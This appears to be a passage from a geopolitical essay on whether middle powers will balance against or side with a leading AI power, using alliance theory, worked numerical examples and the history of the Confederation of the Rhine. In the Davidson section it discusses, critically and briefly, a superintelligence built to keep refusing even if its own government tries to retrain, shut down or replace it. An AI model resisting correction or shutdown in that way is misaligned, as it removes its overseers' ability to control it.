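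Schweller's theory fits this case loosely in one respect. He defines revisionist states as those willing to use military force to get what they want, and most governments that want better AI don't meet that definition. They resemble Estmark more than Velia. His theory still gives them a reason to side with the United States if they see it as a defender of the existing order, but that reason is satisfaction with the order, and the chips would be a bonus. Calling them bandwagoners for profit requires dropping the link between wanting gains and being willing to fight for them. That change seems sensible, but the historical cases of jackals then support the forecast less.

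Wave-of-the-future joining carries over more easily, since it requires no threat and no special offer. A minister who believes that AI will transform the economy, and that American companies will set the standards, may sign up to avoid being left behind. But a government could share the belief about AI without the belief about American companies, and run Chinese open-weight models. A striking Chinese success could also have an effect like Sputnik's and pull such governments toward China.

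Access to a leader's AI differs most from historical rewards in how it affects the follower's later ability to resist the leader. A state that takes a province normally holds it with its own troops, and the province may make it stronger. Schweller cites the historian Roy Douglas, who observed that sharing in a stronger state's conquests also gave weaker states the strength to resist it later. That was one reason for Stalin to accept his share from Hitler. Access to a model over the internet gives the follower no such strength against the leader, because the leader can switch it off. A follower that has rebuilt its ministries and banks around that model may be easier to coerce than before it joined.

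Some AI rewards are less fragile, since a follower can keep installed chips and downloaded weights. Historical rewards could also be temporary, and Hungary had to give back its gains from Czechoslovakia after the Second World War. Louis XIV paid Charles II annually, so those payments resemble AI access more closely than a conquered province does. England made a separate peace with the Dutch in 1674, two years into the war, so this revocable reward did not secure lasting loyalty. But losing the money was much less disruptive than losing a model that hospitals and tax offices relied on would be.

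A rough calculation shows how much the risk of withdrawal might matter. Suppose access to the leader's AI is worth 1 unit a year to a follower, or 10 units over a decade if supply is certain. If there is a 10 percent chance each year, including the first, that the leader permanently cuts the follower off, the expected value over the decade falls to about 5.9. The chance of a cut-off during the decade is about 65 percent, so if a cut-off would also cause disruption that sets the follower back 3 units, the expected value falls to about 3.9. A secure alternative worth only 0.4 units a year would then be slightly better, at 4.

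The calculation leaves out the possibility that the follower might prevent a cut-off by obeying, which is what the leader would want it to conclude. It also assumes that a secure alternative exists, which is more plausible for models than for chips. A state with no alternative will accept a revocable offer if it is worth anything. The leader can make its offer more attractive by selling chips outright or letting partners hold model weights, but either step reduces its power to punish a partner that changes its mind.

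## The view that a large enough lead makes resistance pointless

Walt and Schweller disagree about whether states want to resist a leader, but both mostly assume that a coalition would have some chance of stopping it. Fiammenghi argues that a coalition has this chance only until the leader is far enough ahead. After that, he thinks, even states that dislike the leader will side with it, because they could not stop it.

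### The security curve

Fiammenghi's security curve plots a state's security, meaning its probability of survival, against its power, meaning its capabilities relative to everyone else's. Waltz had already observed that weakness can invite an attack and that great strength can lead other states to arm and band together. This implies that security rises with power and then falls. Fiammenghi adds a final part to the curve, where security rises again.

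At first, almost any increase in power makes a weak state safer. It becomes a more attractive ally, and its existing allies welcome the extra strength. Its rivals may dislike the change, but the threat is still too small to justify the effort of organising a coalition.

The benefits shrink as the state keeps growing. Once it and its allies can deter any likely attacker, the allies gain little from further strength and begin to worry about how much control the state has over them, and some leave. Neutral states realise that they may have to submit if one side wins outright, so they start to choose sides. Fiammenghi calls the peak of the curve the *security threshold*. Beyond it, growth makes the state less safe, because the allies it loses and the enemies it makes outweigh the strength it gains.

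The leader's security rises again at the *absolute security threshold*, the point at which no state or group of states could defeat it. The other states then side with the leader. A state might also reach the threshold by rising too fast for the others to organise against it.

Fiammenghi puts the first threshold at about one-third of the military capabilities in a system of states, such as the European great powers. He takes the figure from Levy and Thompson, who found that Europe's continental powers provoked balancing at around that share. He puts the second threshold at about 45 percent. It would be 50 percent, the point past which the leader is stronger than all the other states combined, if alliances had no drawbacks.

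He admits that one-third may seem arbitrary and expects the figure to be higher when there are only two great powers. He also warns against raising the threshold whenever balancing does not occur. Otherwise nothing could count against the theory, because a lack of balancing would always mean that the leader had passed the upper threshold, as he thinks the United States had after the Cold War.

Fiammenghi's two thresholds refer to military capabilities, and it is very uncertain how much military strength a given share of AI computing power provides. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would put it far past both thresholds if computing power were the right measure.

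### Why he does not count allies

Fiammenghi thinks counts such as Lauer's help explain individual choices but are misleading about the system as a whole. In the Napoleonic Wars, for example, many states sided with France. Apart from the war in Spain and Portugal, Austria fought France almost alone in 1809, as did Russia in 1812. A simple count would suggest that bandwagoning prevailed, yet France's survival was repeatedly at risk. Denmark and Saxony hardly affected France's security, whereas Austria, Britain and Russia could threaten it.

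He therefore proposes to measure the combined effect of all these choices on the leader's security, as an analyst judges a company by its profits rather than by how many goods it sells. By this measure, France was safer in 1739, when it was not overwhelmingly strong, than in 1807, when it was the strongest power in Europe.

For AI, this means a long list of governments buying American models would be weak evidence of whether the American lead is secure. But nobody can observe a probability of survival directly. Analysts have to infer it largely from who opposes the leader and how strong those opponents are, so in practice they still count states but give the powerful ones more weight.

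### A coalition in numbers

The margin can be narrow near the upper threshold. For example, if a leader has a strength of 100 and ten other states have 12 each, the ten have a combined strength of 120, but this falls to 108 if they lose 10 percent to problems coordinating.

| Situation | Coalition | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| All ten states join | 108 | 100 |
| One of the ten stays out | 97.2 | 100 |
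| All ten join, but breaking with the leader costs each 30% of its strength | 75.6 | 100 |
| All ten join a year later, after the leader has grown 30% and the others 5% | 113.4 | 130 |

The leader starts with 100 of the 220 units of strength in the system, or just over 45 percent, which puts it right at Fiammenghi's upper threshold. The coalition could still win, but only if everyone joins promptly and nobody depends much on the leader. In the last row, states lose nothing by breaking with the leader, but a year's delay alone leaves the coalition too weak to win.

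The third row is the most important one for AI. With a 10 percent coordination loss, the other states can no longer match the leader once it has about 47 percent of the system's strength. Dependence in effect lowers this absolute threshold, to about 39 percent if each of them also loses 30 percent of its strength by breaking away.

If the loss from breaking away reached about 44 percent, the upper threshold would fall to one-third, where Fiammenghi expects balancing to begin. The middle part of the curve would then disappear, because other states would lose the ability to resist about when they began to want to.

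These sums leave out the leader's losses from a break, which might include customers, investment and imported parts. In the third row, the leader would have to lose about a quarter of its strength before the coalition could match it. The sums also assume that a coalition must equal the leader to be useful. A defensive coalition could often succeed with less strength, since it only has to make the losses from attacking it outweigh the gains.

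### Why one defection can lead to others

All ten states in the example are needed, because any nine together would be too weak. Each must therefore consider whether all the others will stay. If a member thinks that each of the other nine is 95 percent likely to stay, and that they decide independently, it should put the chance that all nine stay at 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or about 63 percent.

If being in a failed coalition would hurt a state twice as much as being in a successful one would help it, the state should join only when the chance of success is above two-thirds, so 63 percent is not enough. The other nine can make the same calculation. Once a member realises that the others are also close to leaving, it has to lower its estimate of the chance that each will stay, which makes leaving even more attractive. All ten might prefer a successful coalition and still end up siding with the leader.

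A larger coalition would be much less fragile. Twelve states of the same strength could lose two members and still win, and for any one member, the chance that no more than two of the other eleven leave is about 98 percent. Expecting a single defection is therefore dangerous mainly when the coalition needs every member to win.

In reality, the members would not know these numbers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Some might overestimate the leader and give up too early, while others might resist after it has become hopeless.

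Schweller noted that a leader may reward states to keep them out of a coalition against it, but the rewards may not last. Fiammenghi expects a rising state to spend more on such subsidies the further it moves past the first threshold, and to cut them once it passes the second, when it no longer needs anyone's consent. States that foresee this have a reason to stop cooperating while they still can. If they do, the leader will have wasted its money. If cheap access to frontier models is a subsidy of this kind, the terms could worsen just as the recipients run out of alternatives.

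### The Vassal's Wager

Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) reach a similarly bleak conclusion about AI in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They ask what superpowers and middle powers would do if governments failed to agree on a way to prevent the development of dangerous AI. They expect the superpowers to race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

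Their model depends on the automation of AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, whoever has the best system can improve it fastest, so a small lead can become a very large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, explains that people who expect this think AI might even relieve shortages of computing power, for example by speeding up chip design and production. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

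An example with invented numbers shows why a lead of a few months could matter. The leader's AI takes twelve months to double in capability, then six, then three, then one and a half. A rival follows the same path six months later. After a year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. After eighteen months it is twice as capable, and after twenty-two and a half months it is 4.8 times as capable, although the rival is still six months behind. If every doubling took twelve months, the ratio would stay at 1.4.

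Amadori and colleagues argue that such a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, which no other state or group of states could resist. This goes further than Fiammenghi's upper threshold, beyond which a leader is too strong for a coalition to defeat but may still be unable to impose its will everywhere. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could disarm the others with little loss to itself.

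In this model, the race ends in one of three ways. One superpower may permanently dominate the world. A losing superpower may attack to stop the leader's AI programme, which would start a major war. Or people may lose control of the AI, which could cause human extinction.

In the model, middle powers can do little about this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding essential supplies, but Amadori and colleagues expect superpowers to develop their own supply chains within a few years. Although some middle powers have nuclear weapons, using them to deter AI development would be unreliable because it would be unclear which advances would trigger a strike, and there would be no smaller steps to take first. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, is more hopeful that middle powers could use America's need for their help against China as leverage.

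The remaining strategy is what Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must win, keep control of its AI, avoid a devastating war and then respect its ally's sovereignty. The ally would have no recourse if the superpower violated that sovereignty.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning, an 80 percent chance of keeping control, an 80 percent chance of avoiding war and a 70 percent chance of respecting the ally, where each figure assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. The chance that everything goes well is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 27 percent, even though none of the four figures looks especially pessimistic.

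The last probability is the hardest to estimate from past behaviour. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. Allies would have similar doubts. A promise made today may depend on penalties, such as a loss of money or reputation, that would no longer matter to a state with overwhelming power. Governments also change, and the same officials may want different things once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes more feasible if other governments are unsure that such an advantage is possible or that the United States would want to abuse it.

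### Whether the risks count against joining

The 27 percent figure makes the wager look worse than it is, because it does not compare joining with staying out. If a superpower lost control of superintelligent AI, a neutral country would suffer along with the superpower's allies. A major war would also harm neutrals, though perhaps less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly models competitors who cannot change the likelihood of global catastrophe by waiting, whereas in a nuclear standoff each side can survive by waiting.

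With the invented figures, the race has a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of ending without either disaster, whether or not the middle power joins. The useful comparison is therefore between the outcomes when neither disaster happens.

A country might join a patron that has a 60 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 70 percent chance of treating the country well. If the rival superpower wins, the chance of good treatment might be 10 percent. The country's overall chance of good treatment is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46 percent. Staying neutral is better only if the winner, whichever it is, has more than a 46 percent chance of respecting that neutrality. The risks of war and loss of control don't affect this comparison if they are the same for both choices.

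War might not be an equal risk for allies and neutrals, however. An attack on the leader's AI programme could target an ally that hosted the leader's data centres but might spare a neutral, which would give a potential host reason to hesitate.

Middle powers acting together might also improve the odds for everyone. If they could slow the race enough to raise the chances of keeping control and of avoiding war from 80 to 90 percent each, the chance of achieving both would rise from 64 to 81 percent. Even if the winner were only 40 percent likely to respect them, their overall chance of a good outcome would be about 32 percent, compared with 29 percent for a country that joined a race at the original odds.

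The dangers are therefore a stronger argument for stopping or slowing the race than for staying neutral in it. Amadori and colleagues have since proposed that middle powers form a coalition to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence would also serve a superpower's self-interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, but that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without joining such a race. A middle power could therefore help the United States stay ahead in ordinary AI and still oppose a race to superintelligence.

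### Whether AI would decide everything

The main objection to the model is that it makes nearly every outcome depend on who has the most capable AI. That assumption makes the future much easier to predict, but each step from a better AI system to military dominance could fail or take a long time. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have much effect. Others think espionage could quickly erase any lead.

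Nuclear weapons are the clearest obstacle. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed state, the leader would have to be confident of preventing unacceptable retaliation. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that this will be possible, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

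Slow production also hampers the defender. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI greatly sped up the search for ways to defeat such a system, the defender might not be able to modify it in time. Nuclear deterrence also gives little direct protection to Brazil or Japan, which have no nuclear weapons, and it would not stop a leader from cutting off access to its models.

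A middle power may also benefit from AI that it did not invent. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, middle powers hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as innovation, but they are unlikely to gain much independence if advanced models can be used to build better ones. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that a middle power's strategy should depend on how fast frontier AI improves and on the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

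The world closely resembles that of the Vassal's Wager only if progress is fast and the gap is large. If progress is fast but cheap alternatives keep up, a country can change suppliers, and losing access to the best model matters less. Amadori and colleagues could reply that the gap will widen once AI automates AI research. That seems plausible if the leader can also keep others from copying its methods, but their model largely assumes it.

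They accept that their forecast would not hold if progress levelled off before AI could automate its own development. The future would then be harder to predict because no single factor would dominate it, and they list risks instead of giving a detailed forecast. Weaker AI might still produce disruptive weapons, including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. Widespread automation could concentrate power among a few people as unemployment rose, and persuasive AI could manipulate people on a large scale, which they consider especially dangerous for democracies.

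They also expect middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies. This could happen without superintelligence or a victory in a race. In the coalition example, the share of its strength that a member would lose by breaking with the leader would keep rising, perhaps well past 30 percent, even if the leader's AI had stopped improving.

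## The view that dependent states can keep bargaining power

The Vassal's Wager treats a middle power as having almost nothing to bargain with. Other writers on AI think such a state can rely on American models and still negotiate with Washington, provided it has something the United States needs and an alternative to those models. They disagree about how the state can keep both.

### Selling support while the United States needs it

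Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce, say, 99 percent of the world's output. But he thinks China could still win, so Washington needs its allies. He advises Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States only if they can buy frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies and their armed forces get comparable access.

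Allies could make it harder for the United States to break a promise of AI access by hosting data centres, buying large stakes in AI companies, and using so much AI that the companies would lose a lot of money if they cut the allies off. Much later, allies might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access.

They would also need an alternative supplier, and the only one Davidson sees is China. They would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, which he concedes is "pretty far outside the Overton window", the range of policies that politicians will consider. The threat would be hard to believe from Taiwan, which needs American support against China. The Netherlands could make it more plausibly, but it too relies on American protection.

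Davidson thinks guaranteed access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates most of its value when combined with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price and keep only a small share of the gains, the rest of the world could do well without building frontier models.

Davidson proposes a second stage in case access isn't enough. Middle powers would first ask for a pause in AI development, which the United States might refuse. They would then press for a superintelligence that won't help any government subjugate other countries. Americans could still become as rich as they liked. They would give up only the power to dominate other countries, which Davidson thinks matters little to them.

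Davidson wants the bargaining to start early because allied help loses value as the American lead grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that this help would raise the chance of beating China from 60 to 80 percent today, but only from 95 to 97 percent in five years. Washington would then have good reason to make concessions now but little reason later. By helping, allies may also hasten the point at which their help matters little. He therefore suggests that allies make smaller demands now, such as asking Washington to publish the rules that AI systems in the American government must follow.

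The second stage has severe weaknesses, which Davidson concedes. For the arrangement to be binding, the AI would have to keep refusing even if a later American government tried to retrain it, switch it off, replace it or bomb its data centres. The United States would in effect have to hand military and political power to AI permanently. Other countries would also struggle to verify the arrangement. Inspectors would have to examine how developers trained the AI and also judge whether people and other AI systems could overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. A government that fears losing control of AI might well prefer American dominance to this kind of protection.

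### What Leicht thinks middle powers could lose

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that countries without a frontier AI developer will by default get AI's harms without many of its benefits. Criminals abroad can use AI against them, and foreign firms with better AI can undercut their exporters. The American government can tax its AI companies to support people who lose their jobs, but most governments have no such companies to tax. These countries would still grow richer, but they would fall so far behind the leader that they could no longer refuse its demands.

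The argument assumes that having the best model matters. It clearly does where one AI competes directly with another, as in hacking or financial trading, because no fixed level of ability is good enough. It is less obvious for a tax office or a factory, which might manage with a six-month-old model.

Leicht is also wary of self-sufficiency. If a government makes its firms use inferior domestic AI, their costs rise and they need protection too, so trade barriers spread through the economy. South Korea and Taiwan once sheltered their industries and then returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than the outside world. Ageing middle powers would be trying to catch up with a leader that was pulling further ahead.

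In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht warned that countries that fall behind in AI might accept Chinese infrastructure on ruinous terms, or try to slow AI down by restricting chipmaking equipment or regulating heavily. If so, the United States could turn allies into opponents just by neglecting them.

### Integration or a frontier model of their own

Leicht's advice has changed with American policy. In July 2025, Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* advised middle powers to pick a patron and become indispensable to it if the superpowers restricted access to their best models. If the superpowers sold AI freely, as countries sell oil, middle powers could balance between them. In February 2026, Leicht and Ball's *The Race Worth Winning* urged middle powers to focus on adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

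By May, Leicht expected access to become scarce. In *Cut Off*, he gave three reasons: developers fear misuse and copying, running the best models takes scarce chips, and Washington may use access as a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes. He recommended offering American companies cheap power and sites for data centres in exchange for contracts that guarantee access.

The June shutdown of Anthropic's best models led Leicht to take seriously a more drastic option, which is for a group of democracies to build its own frontier model. In *The Moonshot* (2026), he estimates that they could do this for about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about three million advanced chips and their data centres. Staff, many of them hired away from American laboratories, would cost $65 billion. Another $80 billion would fund what he calls "a package of bribes" to keep the support of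 voters and industries.

The most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their ties to the United States and their need for security guarantees. Washington could also tempt members away with investment and exemptions from export controls, so he proposes that they commit money and staff they could not withdraw. If Washington blocked the project's chip supply, the members would withhold chipmaking machines and materials, hoping that Nvidia would lobby on their behalf. That would use up leverage they could otherwise trade for access. The project would in practice be a counter-coalition, although it would aim to own a frontier model, not to weaken the United States.

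Leicht rejects the cheaper option of building models that stay a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States locks up its best models, followers cannot study and copy them, and second-best AI is of little use. If it doesn't, importing is cheaper than building. But access could also be interrupted for a few weeks, as it was in June, and a country with a slightly older model of its own could then keep essential services running. Leicht accepts that such models are useful for tasks that don't need frontier AI, which may include much of a government's work.

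He ends up doubting his own plan. He writes of asking cabinets for $500 billion, "In the real world, none of this will happen." In an interview that month with 80,000 Hours, a research and careers organisation, he again called integration across the alliance the best outcome. He also expected the project's price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes a cheaper first step, in which the same countries pool their supply-chain chokepoints and bargain for access. The Dutch got almost no leverage from ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, because Washington could retaliate in trade, finance and security. A group might withstand that pressure better. If Washington still got its members to give in one by one, the countries would at least learn of this weakness before spending $500 billion.

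### The price of alignment

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) compares four strategies.

| Strategy | What the state does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Dominates one part of the AI supply chain | Needs large investment in a niche that may not stay important |
| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for access | Depends on that superpower's priorities |
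| Share | Pools resources with other states | Needs trust and discipline, and still won't match a superpower's scale |
| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers with some domestic capacity | Takes great expertise and may make every supplier suspicious |

Chatham House considers aligning with a leader reasonable, especially for states with serious security threats or little technical capacity. The United Arab Emirates, for example, used its money and energy supplies to win good terms from the United States. But an aligned state has few options if its patron changes policy. It may have to adopt the patron's standards and values, and it loses access to the rival's technology and markets. The institute recommends "informed dependence", which means putting the terms in writing, employing people who can evaluate foreign systems, and keeping the ability to leave the arrangement.

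It lists Singapore and Japan among the states that could hedge, and says that neither faces an immediate threat to its existence. This seems to conflict with Leicht's view that Japan would stay out of a rival project because it needs American protection. Both could be right if Japan can hedge only in ways that Washington tolerates, such as building Japanese-language models for government offices, but can't mount a challenge at the frontier.

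Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", keeping alternatives at selected layers and accepting dependence at the others. Middle powers would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where who operates the technology matters more than its price. Governments would commit part of their purchasing in advance to give suppliers a market. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, compared with the up to €10 billion of public money on offer for the bloc's planned AI "gigafactories".

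Davidson and Leicht would have middle powers use their place in the chip supply chain as a threat. Brookings thinks this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers should be trying to avoid, and would rather they present mutual dependence as a reason for restraint. It still expects Washington to react, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences or using security ties to discourage members. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell governments that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It is not known whether the department sent it.

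The modular approach has a modest aim, but Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, which is not obviously less than Leicht's frontier project. Existing European and national funds could plausibly supply only tens of billions. The approach would also leave some dependence on the United States. Noetra, the Japanese industrial AI project that Brookings would build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still limit its growth, though Brookings suggests that members stockpile chips together.

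### Caffarra's objection

The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks much of this talk of leverage is self-deception. In an essay, Leicht proposes joint ventures in which American AI laboratories would supply models and European manufacturers would supply industrial data and expertise, so that each side would need the other. Caffarra (2026) replies in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that this would extend Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory.

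*‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) explains that the side with more bargaining power takes most of the gains, and that bargaining power depends on what each side could do without the other. A manufacturer that connects a model to its designs, contracts, prices and correspondence, and runs it on the supplier's computers, soon has no alternative to that supplier. Caffarra doubts that a contract would help, because circumstances change and long-term promises are almost never enforceable.

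Her precedent is Europe's experience with American search engines and app stores. European businesses expected fair treatment because an app store needs apps. But there were two main app stores and some two million apps, so the stores could do without any one of them. The comparison applies better to the thousands of smaller firms that would each sign their own contract than to a large manufacturer with rare data or to governments that negotiate together.

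Leicht's best reply, in *Cut Off*, is that a host country can retaliate without relying on courts. If an American company breaks its promise of access, the country can stop supplying power to the company's data centre, leaving an expensive investment unusable. If Washington orders access to be cut off, it has to face angry American companies.

This would probably deter a company from raising prices or favouring other customers. It is much less reliable against a government that believes its security is at stake, since in June Anthropic had to comply regardless of its commercial interests. The deterrent also weakens over time. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and loses $2 billion of its value each year as its chips age. The host could threaten a loss of $10 billion at the start but only $2 billion after four years, when its own firms would depend more on the models. The host would have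 to keep attracting new investment to maintain its bargaining power.

Caffarra proposes instead that Europe build its own AI infrastructure, helped by open-weight models. Leicht would answer that firms using worse AI will lose customers long before any American cut-off. Whether that is true probably depends on the industry. A machine-tool maker that needs a reliable model trained on its own data has less to lose by avoiding American suppliers than a bank defending itself against the newest hacking tools.

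### An agreement against superintelligence

The Vassal's Wager proposes a coalition against superintelligence in which middle powers would use their influence to try to hold back development until people know how to control the technology, rather than to gain access. The coalition does not require the superpowers to cooperate at the start.

This counter-coalition would oppose a technology more than a state. Its demands would apply to China as well as the United States, and a member could still regard the United States as a friend. In Walt's terms, members would be reacting to an offensive capability that either superpower might acquire. Washington might still see the coalition as directed against the United States, because the country with the largest lead has the most to lose from a halt.

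The coalition would have one advantage over Leicht's frontier project because it would not have to match American spending. It could succeed by making superintelligence too slow or expensive to build. But it would compete with the other proposals for the same resources, since a country cannot send chipmaking equipment to help the United States win, as Davidson suggests, and also withhold it to stop the race. Governments that had already secured guaranteed access would also have more to lose by joining. Davidson regards a pause as a stopgap because he expects someone to build superintelligence eventually, but a delay would still help if researchers used it to make the technology safer.

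### Whether the state could still leave

A government that joins no alliance and praises its own independence can still become unable to oppose its supplier. Brookings describes this happening as foreign platforms spread into factories and public services. Data builds up in proprietary formats, workers learn one company's tools, and ministers become reluctant to disrupt services that voters use. Chatham House warns that such lock-in can develop without anyone choosing it.

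The difference between hedging and slow bandwagoning is therefore whether the state could still leave at a bearable cost. Suppose that breaking with American AI would cost a country 1 percent of a year's national income in the first year, and that this cost grows by half every year. If the government would accept a loss of up to 4 percent to escape a serious American demand, it could leave in the fourth year, when the cost is about 3.4 percent, but not in the fifth, when it is about 5.1 percent. Its official policy might be the same in both years, so the policy alone might not show whether the country is still hedging.

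Keeping alternatives slows the growth in the cost of leaving. If the country spent 0.2 percent of its income each year on backup suppliers and portable data, and this held that growth to 20 percent a year, it could still leave in the eighth year. By then it would have spent 1.6 percent of a year's income, an expensive precaution if no dispute ever arises.

The losses a government will accept also depend on what the leader demands. A government would accept far greater losses to keep territory than to keep a privacy law. A state whose cost of leaving has reached 3 percent might therefore resist a demand for a military base but give way on taxes, data and regulation, one dispute at a time.

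Leicht's joint ventures do badly on this test because either side would lose a lot by leaving. They might still give a middle power influence if the United States would lose enough from a break, but that influence would come from mutual dependence rather than hedging. Davidson's plan has a similar tension, since heavy use of American AI means the companies would lose more from a cut-off, but the user would also lose more by switching to China.

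The test is easier to apply to particular services than to whole countries. An analyst could ask whether a tax office has ever run its systems on a second supplier's model, how long the change took, and whether the government has set aside money and signed contracts to do it again. A backup that nobody has tried may cost much more than the government expects.

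## Whether the leader's conduct decides the response

A government may accept heavy losses to escape a leader that mistreats it, even if it would accept almost none to escape one that leaves it alone. Walt's theory allows for this, but Waltz expects a leader's strength to alarm other states however the leader behaves.

Napoleonic France and the United States around 1900 were both rising powers that won large concessions from other states. Europe eventually united against France, but Britain made no serious attempt to organise anyone against the United States.

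### What Napoleon offered the German states

Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden were medium-sized states in southern Germany, close to both France and Austria. They belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German territories under the Austrian emperor, and had more reason to fear Austria than France. In *Bayern und die deutsche Erhebung wider Napoleon I*, a study based on Bavarian state archives, Doeberl calls distrust of Austria the strongest motive for siding with France.

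Napoleon also offered rewards. Schweller recounts that in a treaty of August 1805, Napoleon pledged to increase the "power and splendour" of Bavaria's ruling house in return for 20,000 troops. Austria made Bavaria's choice easier by invading it in September. Baden and Württemberg also joined France.

After beating Austria and Russia at Austerlitz that December, Napoleon quickly rewarded his allies. The rulers of Bavaria and Württemberg became kings, and Baden's became a grand duke. Napoleon also married his stepson to the Bavarian king's daughter and a relative of his wife to the heir of Baden, according to Hicks in *The Confederation of the Rhine*. The three states annexed free cities, church lands and the territories of lesser princes. Between 1803 and 1810, Württemberg roughly doubled in size and Baden grew about fourfold.

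In July 1806 sixteen German states left the Empire and formed the Confederation of the Rhine. Its founding treaty, published by e-archiv.li as *Rheinbunds-Akte*, gave Nuremberg to Bavaria and let the larger members tax, judge and conscript the subjects of their small neighbours. It also made Napoleon the Confederation's "Protector". Any continental war that he or a member fought immediately became a war for all of them, but no member could mobilise until he invited it to. A ruler who wanted to give up sovereignty could transfer it only to another member.

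The treaty provided for an assembly in Frankfurt to settle disputes. The assembly never met, largely because Bavaria and Württemberg did not want a new authority above them, so each state dealt with Napoleon separately.

Every member of the Confederation of the Rhine owed Napoleon soldiers. Württemberg's quota is 10,000 in the treaty text on e-archiv.li but 12,000 in the 1823 Encyclopaedia Britannica. *Württembergische Konskriptionsordnung im Vergleich zu anderen Rheinbundstaaten* (Stein, 2007) also gives 12,000, and calculates how heavily the quotas fell on each population. The figures for the invasion of Russia come from James's *German Soldiers in Russia, 1812*.

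| State | Quota | Inhabitants per soldier owed | Sent to Russia in 1812 | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | 30,000 | 117 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Württemberg | 12,000 | 101 | 15,000 | 500 |
| Baden | 8,000 | 116 | 7,000 | not given |

Scholars dispute how willingly the three states joined. Schweller treats them as volunteers who wanted land. Whiteneck denies that they were allies and quotes the historian Stuart Woolf, who wrote that Napoleon forced their rulers to collaborate. In 1805 Bavaria had a real choice between France and Austria, and siding against Austria was balancing in Walt's sense. But by the summer of 1806 Austria had lost and French troops were still in southern Germany. The kings of Bavaria and Württemberg tried to resist the Confederation treaty before they signed it.

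### What the alliance cost

The burdens began at once. Doeberl reports that French troops who stayed behind in 1806 requisitioned so much that many Bavarian peasants abandoned their farms and some killed themselves. The wife of Maximilian von Montgelas, Bavaria's chief minister, wrote to the French foreign minister that she had loved the French who drove out her country's enemies but loathed those who now lived at its expense. French tariffs later cut off Bavarian producers from old markets in Italy, the Rhineland and Belgium.

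The rewards also shrank. Bavarian troops fought well in 1807, but Bavaria gained nothing from the peace. According to Hicks, the war of 1809 against Austria cost it 22 million gulden, about two years' revenue. A settlement in 1810 gave Bavaria Salzburg and Bayreuth, so Hicks is too harsh in saying the war brought no return, but Bavaria had to hand southern Tyrol to Napoleon's Kingdom of Italy. Napoleon also married the Austrian emperor's daughter that year, which alarmed the Bavarian government because it had joined him largely for protection against Austria.

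Smaller members fared much worse. In December 1810 Napoleon annexed Oldenburg, Arenberg and the two Salm principalities, partly to stop smuggling from Britain, even though all four belonged to the Confederation and he was its Protector.

Yet the southern states stayed allied with France. Montgelas regarded dependence on France as a passing phase and, according to the Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, saw the alliance as a cool calculation that Bavaria could revise when necessary. The historian Lothar Gall, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Confederation of the Rhine*, argues that the German rulers stayed loyal because opposing Napoleon would have meant renouncing the power he had given them.

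### When the allies left

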